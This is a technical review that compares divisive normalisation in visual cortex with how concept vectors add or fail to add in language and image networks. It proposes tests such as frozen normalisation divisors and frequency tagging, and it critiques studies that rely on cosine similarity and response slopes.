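| Addition, then a shared divisor | 0° | Both fall as strengths rise, and the weaker concept's weight is lower | Shrinks the response by the same fraction in every unit |
| Addition, then each neuron's own nonlinearity | Usually above 0° | Differs between neurons | None |
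| Conjunction units | Above 0°, and larger when both concepts are strong | No weights fit a unit that is silent for each concept alone | Can produce a response when neither concept does so alone |

For example, if the background has length 10 and the two concepts have lengths 3 and 10, a shared divisor gives the shorter concept a weight of 0.72 and the longer one a weight of 0.98. This competition is milder than the one Busse and colleagues found in cats.

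The hypotheses can be true at the same time. In a transformer, a conjunction unit is often a neuron with a threshold that neither concept can reach alone. A shared divisor can also act before each neuron's own nonlinearity, as it usually does in a transformer's feed-forward layers. *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1* models macaque cortex in the same order, dividing the excitation and then raising the result to a power. The practical aim is therefore to find how much of a shortfall each process explains.

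### A concept that does not drive the unit

The last column of the table matters most, because a neuron's own saturation can imitate most other signs of normalisation. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* uses a simple version of the normalisation equation:

R = (c₁L₁ + c₂L₂) / (c₁ + c₂ + σ).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the contrasts, and L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly each grating drives the recorded site. A unit with L₁ = L₂ = 60 and σ = 20 per cent responds with 43 to either grating alone at 50 per cent contrast and with 50 to the plaid.

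A unit that ignores all other units can still level off as its own drive increases, according to R = 60d / (d + 20), where d is the total contrast of the gratings that drive it. If both gratings drive it equally, it also gives 43 for each grating alone and 50 for the two together. The normalisation index is 0.26 for both this unit and the previous one, and no change of contrast would distinguish them.

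When a second grating that drives neither unit appears, the normalised unit's response falls from 43 to 25 because the divisor still includes that grating. The saturating unit's response stays at 43 because its own input has not changed. A fall in the response therefore points to an influence from outside the unit, such as a pool.

In a language model, a random vector could serve as the mask. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any given concept vector, so it barely drives a unit that responds to that concept. It still lengthens the residual stream, so a shared divisor should shrink the unit's response. Suppose a concept vector of the same length suppresses the unit more than random vectors do. If both lengthen the stream equally, the next divisor cannot explain the difference. Random vectors of matched length are an established control for steering, but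 using them as masks to measure pooling is a proposal.

### How overlapping directions imitate suppression

A unit that doesn't respond to a concept may still receive input from it. Suppose anger gives an MLP neuron an input of 5, rain gives it −2, and the neuron turns negative numbers into zero. It responds with 5 to anger, 0 to rain and 3 to both. The inputs add exactly (5 − 2 = 3) and nothing is divided, yet the index is 0.25 and rain seems to suppress the neuron without driving it. The responses fail to add only because the neuron outputs 0 rather than −2 for rain alone.

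Such cases are probably common in language models. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and a neuron that reads one feature will receive small positive or negative inputs from many others. Similar cases may occur in cortex. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that specific combinations of orientation, stripe width, position and size suppress neurons in macaque V1, and that these features seem unrelated to the ones that excite the neurons.

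In a transformer, recording the neuron's input before the nonlinear function solves this, because the −2 is visible there. The closest equivalent in cortex is a neuron's voltage, which is much harder to measure in hundreds of neurons at once.

Competition between units can also look like division. In sparse coding, units compete to represent an image with as few active units as possible. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* found that this competition reproduces cross-orientation suppression, including its dependence on contrast, although the model's responses do not saturate. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem because some keep only a fixed number of the strongest dictionary entries. Adding a second concept could then cause the first concept's entry to be dropped, even if both concepts were fully present in the activation. A test for addition should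 therefore start with the activations rather than the autoencoder's entry strengths.

### Subtraction and division

Varying the strength of a concept can distinguish overlap from a shared divisor. Suppose a unit responds with 4 to a concept and with 8 when the concept is twice as strong. The experimenter then adds a second concept at a fixed strength.

| | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| First concept alone | 4 | 8 |
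| With a second concept that subtracts 1 | 3 | 7 |
| With a second concept that divides by 4/3 | 3 | 6 |

A single strength cannot distinguish the two, because both give 3. Overlap removes a fixed amount, while division removes a fixed fraction.

The fraction of its response that the first concept keeps is only approximately constant if that concept contributes much to the divisor. With a background of 10 and a second concept of 10, the first concept keeps 72 per cent of its response at length 3 and 76 per cent at length 6. The difference can be far larger in cortex. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* cites recordings from cat V1 in which the ratio of the plaid response to the test grating response was 0.11 at low test contrast and 0.71 at high contrast. The normalisation equation predicts a large change of this kind, so someone who expected a constant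 fraction would wrongly reject division. The comparison works best when the first concept is weak relative to the rest of the stream.

Steering also allows a simpler test, in which the experimenter compares adding the second concept's vector with subtracting it. Subtracting it reverses the effect of overlap, but leaves the effect of division the same if the vector is at right angles to the rest of the stream, because the total length is the same either way. For example, suppose a neuron's input from the first concept is 4, the second concept contributes −1, and the larger divisor multiplies everything by 0.75. Adding the second vector gives (4 − 1) × 0.75 = 2.25, and subtracting it gives (4 + 1) × 0.75 = 3.75. The average, 3, is what division alone would give, and half the difference, 0.75, comes from the overlap.

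This proposed test would have to use the neuron's input, because a threshold could distort one of the two measurements. The experimenter would also have to remove any part of the second vector that points along the stream, since that part would make the stream longer in one case and shorter in the other.

### Holding the divisor fixed

The most direct test uses the same divisor in every condition. With a background of 10, a concept of length 3 is divided by 10.44, which gives 0.287. Adding a second concept of length 10 increases the divisor and reduces the first concept to 0.208. If the experimenter keeps the divisor at 10.44, the first concept stays at 0.287. Any shortfall that remains with the divisor fixed cannot come from that divisor.

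*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that LayerNorm is linear if its standard deviation is treated as a constant. Interpretability researchers often treat it this way when tracing an output back to its causes. Edin and colleagues do so because removing one component shortens the residual stream vector. The normalisation layer then amplifies the remaining components, which makes the removed one seem less important than it was. Their method changes only how gradients are calculated in the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same.

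A test for addition has to fix the divisor while the model runs forward, which would also help to interpret other experiments. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models that combine two kinds of attention, deleting the four largest entries of the residual stream before each full attention layer reduced average accuracy by 22 to 64 per cent. Such large entries make up much of the stream's length, so deleting them also shrinks the divisor and enlarges the remaining entries after division. Repeating the deletion with a fixed divisor would separate the effect of losing the entries from the effect of this rescaling.

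The proposed method for concepts is to record the divisor for the neutral prompt and use it for all four matched prompts. Freezing one layer at a time is safest, since Heimersheim found that fixing every divisor in GPT-2 at once broke the model. Freezing one layer does not undo the effects of earlier divisors or of the competition within softmax attention. The experimenter can measure those effects by comparing the four prompts in the raw stream, after the normalisation layer, at the neurons' inputs and at their outputs, in turn. The first point where the sum fails shows which process is responsible.

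In feed-forward layers that multiply two weighted sums, the divisor scales both sums. If each sum is scaled by 0.96, their product is scaled by about 0.92, so the shortfall in such a unit can be about twice the shortfall in its input stream.

### Frequency tagging

Neuroscientists can also detect interactions by making each stimulus flicker at its own rate, as Busse and colleagues did. If one grating flickers f₁ times a second and another f₂ times, a linear system responds only at those two frequencies. A system that multiplies the two signals also responds at their sum and difference, because

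cos(2πf₁t) × cos(2πf₂t) = ½ cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t) + ½ cos(2π(f₂ − f₁)t).

These extra responses, at sums and differences of the two original frequencies, are called intermodulation. Measuring suppression requires only the responses at the original frequencies, but intermodulation can reveal more about the mechanism.

Cunningham, Baker and Peirce (2017), in *Measuring nonlinear signal combination using EEG*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 people. They showed them plaids in which one grating flickered 2.3 times a second and the other 3.75 times. In some plaids, the two gratings had equally wide stripes and merged into a checkerboard. In others, one grating's stripes were three times as wide as the other's, and people saw two transparent patterns.

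Both kinds of plaid produced a response at 6.05 times a second, the sum of the two rates. Only the checkerboards produced a clear response at 12.1 times a second, twice the sum. One grating suppressed the other by about the same amount in both kinds of plaid, so suppression alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues then simulated three systems. The first, in which each channel saturated separately, produced no intermodulation. Adding a normalisation pool produced a strong response at the sum of the two frequencies and a slight one at twice the sum. Adding a second stage that detected both gratings together made the response at twice the sum larger, as in the recordings.

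The frequencies alone do not identify the mechanism. *Interocular suppression in chromoluminance patterns measured with SSVEP* notes that normalisation can generate intermodulation. The response at twice the sum can arise if the brain distorts each signal separately and then combines them, or if it combines them first and then distorts the result. *Expectation and attention increase the integration of top-down and bottom-up signals* compared these two orders in a different task and favoured distorting the signals separately first. Cunningham and colleagues judged their models by which frequencies appeared, not by a formal measure of fit, so their evidence for a conjunction stage is only suggestive.

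A normalisation model can also predict suppression correctly but get intermodulation wrong. The model in *Interaction between steady-state visually evoked potentials at nearby flicker frequencies* could not explain why parallel and non-parallel masks produced different intermodulation patterns. Measuring suppression alone would not have exposed this failure, which is a reason to include the intermodulation frequencies when comparing models.

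Finding no intermodulation is only weak evidence that a brain adds its inputs. *Rapid invisible frequency tagging (RIFT) does not evoke intermodulation components* found none with flicker too fast for people to notice, even though V1 combines stimuli nonlinearly. According to *A collaborative guide to Rapid Invisible Frequency Tagging (RIFT)*, the sum of two such flicker frequencies is usually too high to detect, and their difference overlaps with the brain's own rhythms. The guide recommends always including a condition without flicker.

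### Tagging concepts in a language model

An experimenter could vary the strengths of two concept vectors at different rates over a series of runs. Over 100 runs, for example, the first strength could rise and fall five times and the second seven times. The output of a unit that responds to the first concept would then contain different frequencies depending on whether the concepts' effects add or are normalised.

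| Cause | Frequencies in the unit's response |
|---|---|
| Plain addition, no overlap | 5 |
| Overlap with the second concept | 5 and 7 |
| The unit's own nonlinearity, no overlap | 5, 10, 15 and so on |
| Shared divisor | 5 and 7, with sums and differences such as 12 and 2 |

This use of frequency tagging is a proposal, but it has two advantages over the original. A transformer has no background rhythms. Runs on separate copies of the same prompt also do not affect one another, so no filtering over time weakens the faster frequencies. Overlap followed by a nonlinear function would also produce the frequencies 12 and 2, so the experimenter should again measure the neuron's input. If those frequencies disappear when the experimenter freezes the divisor, the divisor caused them.

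The effect would be small. With a background of length 10 and two concepts whose lengths vary between 0 and 3, the response at 12 is about 1 per cent of the response at 5. Many models run with numbers accurate to only about 0.4 per cent, so the experimenter should use more precise arithmetic.

### Predicting untested combinations

More flexible rules usually fit the same data better, so the fairest comparison is between predictions for data not used in the fit. A grid of five contrasts, including zero, for each of two gratings contains eight conditions with one grating and 16 with both (plaids). The normalised unit and the saturating unit described earlier fit the eight single-grating conditions equally well. If the second grating does not drive the unit, their predictions for the plaids differ greatly, so responses to the plaids can be used to distinguish them.

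Leaving out whole pairs of concepts tests a rule for combining two concept vectors more strictly than leaving out a few strengths at random. The random test is too easy because a flexible rule can guess each missing response from its neighbours on the grid. A rule that applies only to anger and rain is of little use, even if it predicts the response at every strength of that pair.

A transformer allows an even stricter test of the shared divisor, without fitted constants. The experimenter measures the divisors and the responses to single concepts, then uses the RMSNorm formula to predict the joint response after that layer. Fitted models are still necessary for the combined effect of many layers, because attention and thousands of nonlinear neurons have no comparably simple formula.

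### Noise limits

A neuron's response to the same grating varies from trial to trial, whereas a transformer's activations are almost identical each time it processes the same prompt. In a transformer, variation between prompts takes the place of this noise. For example, a sentence about an angry man in the rain differs from one about an angry dog in the snow in many ways unrelated to addition.

This variation especially affects the angle from the plane, because random errors almost always point out of the plane. An error a tenth as long as the joint response adds about 6 degrees. If the error for each prompt is as long as the response, reducing it to a tenth of that length requires averaging over about 100 prompts.

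The experimenter could split the prompts in half to find how large an angle noise alone would produce. They would use one half to estimate the plane and the other to get a second estimate of the response to anger alone. That response should lie in the plane, so any angle between it and the plane is due to noise. The angle for the joint response is evidence against a weighted sum only if it is clearly larger than this noise angle.

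Ringach found that the largest single component of variability in mouse V1, which accounted for 10 to 50 per cent of the variance, pointed in nearly the same direction as the average response. It therefore barely affects the angle, but it would change the normalisation index if the mice ran more during the plaids than during the gratings.

### Choosing the units

Interpretability researchers often look for neurons or autoencoder features that respond clearly to a single concept. Selecting units this way can bias a test of addition, as Ringach suspects the selection of well-tuned cells did in cats. It would exclude a neuron that responds only to anger and rain together, so the remaining units could stay close to the plane even if the whole layer did not.

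This bias is easy to avoid in a language model, because the experimenter can record every unit in a layer. Even Ringach, who did not require neurons to be tuned, could include only those active enough to show up in his images. If a study has to select units, it should also include those that respond only to the joint prompt.

Selection can also make suppression appear where none exists. Suppose many neurons have a true response of 8 to anger, and an experimenter keeps those that happened to give 10 in one set of prompts. If rain has no effect on them, their average response to the joint prompts will be about 8, which looks like a 20 per cent reduction. Using one set of prompts to choose the neurons and another to measure their responses removes this error. Lyall and colleagues took a similar precaution by checking their neurons' preferred combinations of whiskers on separate trials.

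## What tests on artificial networks have found

Researchers have repeated the two-object experiment from monkey cortex on image-recognition networks with few changes, because they can show a network the same kind of pictures. Tests on language models differ more from the original experiment. Most compare the vector for a combined text with the sum of the vectors for its parts, but only in direction, not length.

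### Two objects in an image network

Many image-recognition networks are convolutional, meaning they pass small filters over a picture, then pass more filters over the result, and repeat this through many layers. Neuroscientists often compare the last few layers, which combine information from the whole picture, with the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, where a neuron's response to two objects together is roughly the average of its responses to each alone.

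Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Each test picture had one of four images above the centre of a grey background and one of four others below it, giving 16 pairs. In AlexNet's second-last layer, responses to the pairs varied more than in monkeys and were typically between the average and the sum of the responses to the two images alone. Responses were also in this range on average in every layer tested in both networks, including the output layers, where a softmax function makes the units compete. Tripp plotted the 100 units with the strongest responses to pairs, which favours large joint responses, but a random selection of units gave a similar pattern.

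In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested trained networks for a set of brain-like properties, including averaging. They presented 49 objects at three positions, alone and in 200 pairs and 200 triplets, and plotted each unit's response to the objects together against the sum of its responses to each one alone. Near the end of VGG-16, the slopes were 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets, compared with 0.5 and 0.33 for exact averaging. The slopes fell almost steadily through the later layers towards the values in monkeys, 0.55 and 0.37.

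The two studies agree about VGG-16 more than their conclusions suggest. A slope of 0.60 is between averaging and addition, as Tripp found, but it also converts to 0.25 on the normalisation index of Zayyad and colleagues, which is close to the monkeys' 0.29.

Jacob and colleagues also tested a version of VGG-16 with random weights. Its slope was exactly 0.5, because every picture affected the network in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.98 between the responses to any two images. If a unit's response is 10 to the first object, 10 to the second and 10 to both together, its joint response is half the sum even though it does not distinguish between the objects. The researchers rightly dismissed this averaging as trivial.

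A milder form of the same problem could affect trained networks. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for an empty background, 11 when either of two objects is shown alone, and 12 when both are shown. The objects' effects add exactly, but the joint response is only about 0.55 times the sum of the single responses, the same ratio as in monkeys. Jacob and colleagues compared raw activations without subtracting a baseline, so some of the apparent averaging in VGG-16 may come from activity unrelated to the objects.

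### Thirty-two networks

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended this test to 32 networks. They recorded units in the penultimate layer and again expected slopes of 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets. One comparison covered 14 architectures trained to recognise objects in the same photographs. Some were convolutional and others were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

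Averaging was present in all 14 networks. It was also present in nine networks trained on objects, scenes or faces, and in eight that differed in their training method, including some that learned without labels. Some other properties depended on the architecture. Many of the convolutional networks followed Weber's law, under which the perceived difference between two lengths depends on their ratio, but none of the vision transformers trained on objects did.

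However, Rajesh and colleagues used a weak criterion for calling a property "present". They scored each property from −1 to 1 and counted any positive score as evidence for it. The averaging score comes from the slope, and a network that added its responses exactly would also have a positive slope, of 1. The result for all 14 architectures therefore rules out very little unless the slopes are also close to 0.5 and 0.33.

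Rajesh and colleagues suggest that averaging emerges because networks have to recognise images. The slope alone cannot establish this, because the untrained VGG-16 reaches 0.5 without recognising anything. A better test would also check that the units distinguish between objects and compare each network with an untrained copy.

Sharing this one property also does not make a network similar to the brain overall. Rajesh and colleagues combined their tests into a single score, where 1 is a perfect match, and the 32 networks scored between 0.09 and 0.14.

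### The same pictures in human cortex and networks

Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) compared brains and networks more directly in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*. They used brain scans of ten people who had viewed pictures of bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes, alone and in pairs, and gave comparable pictures to five convolutional networks. The scans covered the lateral occipital cortex, an area that responds to objects and corresponds roughly to the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. The smallest unit in such a scan is a voxel, a block of tissue containing millions of neurons.

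Eight of the 15 network layers had average slopes statistically indistinguishable from the human one. The table gives some of the measured slopes.

| Source of the responses | Slope for pairs | Slope for triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact addition | 1 | 1 |
| Exact averaging | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Monkey inferotemporal neurons | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Human lateral occipital cortex | 0.56 | Not tested |
| VGG-16, last fully connected layer | 0.60 | 0.42 |
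| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 0.66 | Not tested |
| GoogLeNet, a pooling layer | 0.53 | Not tested |
| ResNet-50, final layer | 0.58 | Not tested |

Individual slopes differed more between the human voxels and the network units than the averages suggest. About 75 per cent of the voxels had slopes between 0.45 and 0.55, but only 5 to 35 per cent of the units did, depending on the layer. If half the units in a layer had a slope of 0.2 and half had a slope of 0.9, the mean would be 0.55 although no unit averaged its inputs. The GoogLeNet layer in the table has one of the best mean slopes, but its responses did not cluster around a single line as the voxels' responses did.

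Mocz and colleagues then compared whole response patterns by correlating the response to each pair with the average of the responses to its two members shown alone. In people, this correlation was as high as measurement noise allowed. In the networks it was above 0.8, but only the final layer of ResNet-50 matched the human result. Feedback connections did not help. CORnet-S, which uses them to imitate the visual system, did no better than the other networks. Training ResNet-50 to rely more on shape than on texture brought some unit slopes closer to the human value but did not bring the patterns any closer.

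They conclude that these networks distort an object's representation when another object is present, and that the human brain does not. The contrast is probably real, but comparing voxels with single units exaggerates it. A voxel pools so many neurons that their differences largely cancel, so its slope would be close to 0.55 even if theirs varied widely. Single neurons in monkeys, like the network units, follow the averaging rule only loosely. A fairer comparison would average large random groups of network units before measuring their slopes.

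The pattern measure also cannot distinguish whether a joint response is closer to the average of the single responses or to their sum, because a correlation does not change when one pattern becomes twice as strong. The human patterns show that the two objects contribute about equally in every voxel, but only the slopes show that the result is closer to an average than to a sum.

### Averaging without division

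VGG-16 is the clearest evidence that a slope near 0.5 does not require a divisive step. Before its final output, the network consists of weighted sums, a function that sets negative values to zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of the image. None of these steps divides a unit's drive by the activity of a pool of units, and Mocz and colleagues point out that networks of this kind lack the sideways or feedback connections such a pool could act through.

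A unit that responds to several objects with the largest of its single-object responses can produce nearly the same slopes as one that averages them. Suppose the single-object responses are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A straight line fitted to the joint responses against the sum of the single-object responses has a slope of 0.50 for pairs and 0.30 for triplets. If the line has to pass through zero, the slopes are 0.64 and 0.48. The VGG-16 values of 0.60 and 0.42 are between these two sets.

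VGG-16 may not work this way. Each of its pools covers only neighbouring positions, and its fully connected layers then take weighted sums over the whole picture. In those layers, an object can also reduce a unit's response by contributing a negative input, as rain did in the example of the neuron that responds to anger. Many combinations of these steps could give a slope of about 0.6.

Vision transformers use division in both their normalisation layers and softmax attention. If their slopes are also close to 0.5, the same pattern occurs in networks with and without division. None of these four studies varied the contrast of one object while keeping the other's fixed, which the tests of normalisation in V1 did.

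Pairing a unit's preferred object with one that produces no response on its own would separate some of the explanations. The second object should halve the unit's response if the unit averages its responses to the two objects, but leave it unchanged if the unit takes the larger response.

### Why cosine similarity misses a shared divisor

No published study appears to have varied the strengths of two concepts in a language model and fitted a normalisation model to its neurons' responses. Qin and colleagues edited names and roles in the activations, but always at full strength. Most other tests use cosine similarity to measure how closely the vector for a combined text matches the sum of the vectors for its parts.

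The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bars stand for length. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying u by a positive number c multiplies both the top and the bottom by c, so the result stays the same.

A divisor shared by every unit also scales the whole vector without changing its direction, so cosine similarity cannot detect it, whether it shortens the sum by 4 per cent or by half. The slope used for image networks has the opposite weakness, because it measures the size of the joint response but not how closely individual units follow the line. The earlier responses A = (8, 0, 4) and B = (0, 8, 4), which sum to (8, 8, 8), illustrate the difference. The slopes here are for a line through zero.

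| Rule | Joint response | Slope | Cosine with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact addition | (8, 8, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| Shared factor of one half | (4, 4, 4) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.2 | (7.2, 1.6, 4.4) | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Outside the plane | (2, 2, 10) | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Averaging is indistinguishable from perfect addition if a study reports only the cosine, and hard to tell from the two rules below it if the study reports only the slope. Both measures come from the same data, so a study that reports one could report the other without collecting more data.

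Cosine similarity can also be high for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Suppose again that every text produces a background vector of length 10, and that each of two concepts adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it and to each other. The sum of the two single-concept vectors contains the background twice. Its cosine with the vector for a text with both concepts is 0.982 if the model adds them exactly, 0.979 if it drops one, and 0.978 if it drops both. Subtracting the background from each vector first gives a cosine of 1 for exact addition and 0.71 when one concept is missing.

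*Quantifying Compositionality* offers a partial remedy. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) compares the similarities for GPT and Llama embeddings with those from 100 random permutations of the data. To compare layers, it uses

(real similarity − permuted similarity) / (1 − permuted similarity).

A layer with a real similarity of 0.95 and a permuted similarity of 0.90 scores 0.5, and so does a layer with 0.60 and 0.20, although the first would seem far more additive on raw cosines. This correction removes the similarity that all texts share, but it still cannot detect a shared divisor.

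### Questions about places

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) tested whether concepts add, using questions about districts in the United Kingdom, in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*. A question might ask whether one district is west of another and borders it. They compared the model's vector for this question with the sum of its vectors for the separate questions about direction and the border. They did this at every layer of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using 1,000 questions that combined two concepts and 1,000 that combined three.

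Cosine similarity was consistently higher for two concepts than for three. The Mistral models had the lowest similarity and the most variation across layers, while the Qwen models showed much the same pattern as Llama. Radouane and colleagues conclude that most of the models represent these combinations additively.

The difference between two and three concepts can arise even if concepts add exactly. The sum of three questions includes the background three times, so it points more towards the background than the combined question does. In the example with lengths of 10 and 3, exact addition gives a cosine of 0.98 for two concepts and 0.95 for three.

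The researchers obtained each vector by averaging the activations over all the tokens in a question, which also favours a high score. Suppose a combined question consists of two ten-token questions placed end to end, and a model processes each token independently. The vector for the whole is then exactly the average of the two separate vectors, so its cosine with their sum is 1 even though the model has not combined anything. Pooling over positions can have the same effect in an image network.

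Radouane and colleagues also trained probes on each layer's vectors to predict the answers. If a probe's scores for the simpler questions add, their sum should track its score for the combined question. On yes-or-no questions, the average correlation between the two was 0.98 to 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.33 to 0.53 for the Mistral models. When the probes instead received the summed vectors, their predicted probabilities correlated with those for the combined questions at 0.58 to 0.80 for Llama and Qwen and 0.05 to 0.23 for Mistral. The second test is closer to the additive claim, and even the Llama and Qwen models did noticeably worse on it.

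These correlations also do not measure scale, so a combined score that is always half the sum would still correlate perfectly with it. The poor results for Mistral may have a technical cause as well. A probe that only had to identify which kinds of concept a question contained was more than 99.9 per cent accurate on the other models but 53 to 58 per cent accurate on the Mistral ones. That task requires little more than noticing words such as "north" or "close", so it would be surprising if the information were absent. The probes may have failed to learn from vectors with an unusual range of values.

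### Words and their pieces

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested addition within single words. Some words are a single token in a model's vocabulary but can also be split into smaller tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". The researchers gave six models 3,432 such words, recorded separate vectors for each word and each piece, and then added the vectors for the pieces.

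The researchers used 2,745 of the words to find the single rotation that best turned the sum of the vectors for a word's pieces into the vector for the whole word. They then applied this rotation to the sums for the remaining 687 words and checked how often the nearest whole word by cosine similarity was the right one. Adding the pieces worked better than multiplying them or taking their difference, in every model and at every layer.

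The six models fell into three groups.

| Models | Match between summed pieces and whole words |
|---|---|
| Aya-expanse and Gemma 2 | High throughout, especially in the first and last layers |
| Falcon and Qwen2.5 | Good in early layers, then lower in later ones |
| Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | Moderate at the initial token vectors, then almost immediately lost |

The versions of these models without instruction tuning fell into the same groups, so the differences probably arise earlier in training. All the matches improved when the models processed both pieces together, and the Llama models' matches were high in their middle layers. Llama may therefore need to process two pieces in context before their vectors add up to something resembling the word.

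A high score on this test means that the sums are arranged relative to one another much as the words are, which is weaker than either linear superposition or subspace invariance. The test ignores vector length and allows a rotation, so a sum does not have to point in a similar direction to the whole word. If a model turned every sum through 90 degrees in the same way, the test's rotation would undo this and the score would be perfect, even though every joint response was far outside the plane of its parts.

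The pieces of a word are not necessarily concepts. For example, neither "li" nor "mit" contributes part of the meaning of "limit". As might be expected, the summed pieces matched the whole word better for words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", than for words that cannot be broken down. But the sums kept some information even where the match was poor. A probe could use them to tell the two kinds of word apart with a score above 80 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for guessing.

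### Phrases and sentences

For ordinary phrases, adding the word vectors predicts the direction of the phrase's vector surprisingly well. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that, in embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. The sum was closer than the vector for either word alone, and much closer than the vector for an unrelated phrase about a green door. A background component shared by all the vectors is unlikely to explain this, because the single-word vectors would contain it too.

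*Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (2025) comes closer to the geometry of the cortical experiments. It projects the embedding of a sentence that combines the content of two others onto the plane spanned by their embeddings. The projection mostly falls roughly midway between those two embeddings, so the two sentences contribute about equally. However, projection discards whatever lies outside the plane. Embeddings 5 degrees and 55 degrees from the plane could have the same projected direction, so this result measures the balance of the weights, not subspace invariance.

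Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested how 12 models handle adjectives and nouns, but their tests bear on the reading claim, not on addition. In one task, a model has to recognise that a red car is a red vehicle but that a small elephant is not a small animal. They trained linear probes on every fifth layer to predict such judgements. The probes did better than chance throughout and usually did best in the middle layers.

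Another task used cosine similarity to check whether the models represented "coat" as closer to "trenchcoat", which is a kind of coat, than to "turncoat", which is not. They did so more often than chance would predict.

Dhar and colleagues found that a model can have good representations and still give poor answers. On a test of whether adding an adjective preserves a sentence's meaning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78 out of 100, but its instruction-tuned version scored 21 and the larger 14-billion-parameter model scored 13. The probes' results changed much less between versions. A model's failure to answer a question about a combination is therefore poor evidence that the concepts fail to combine in its activations.
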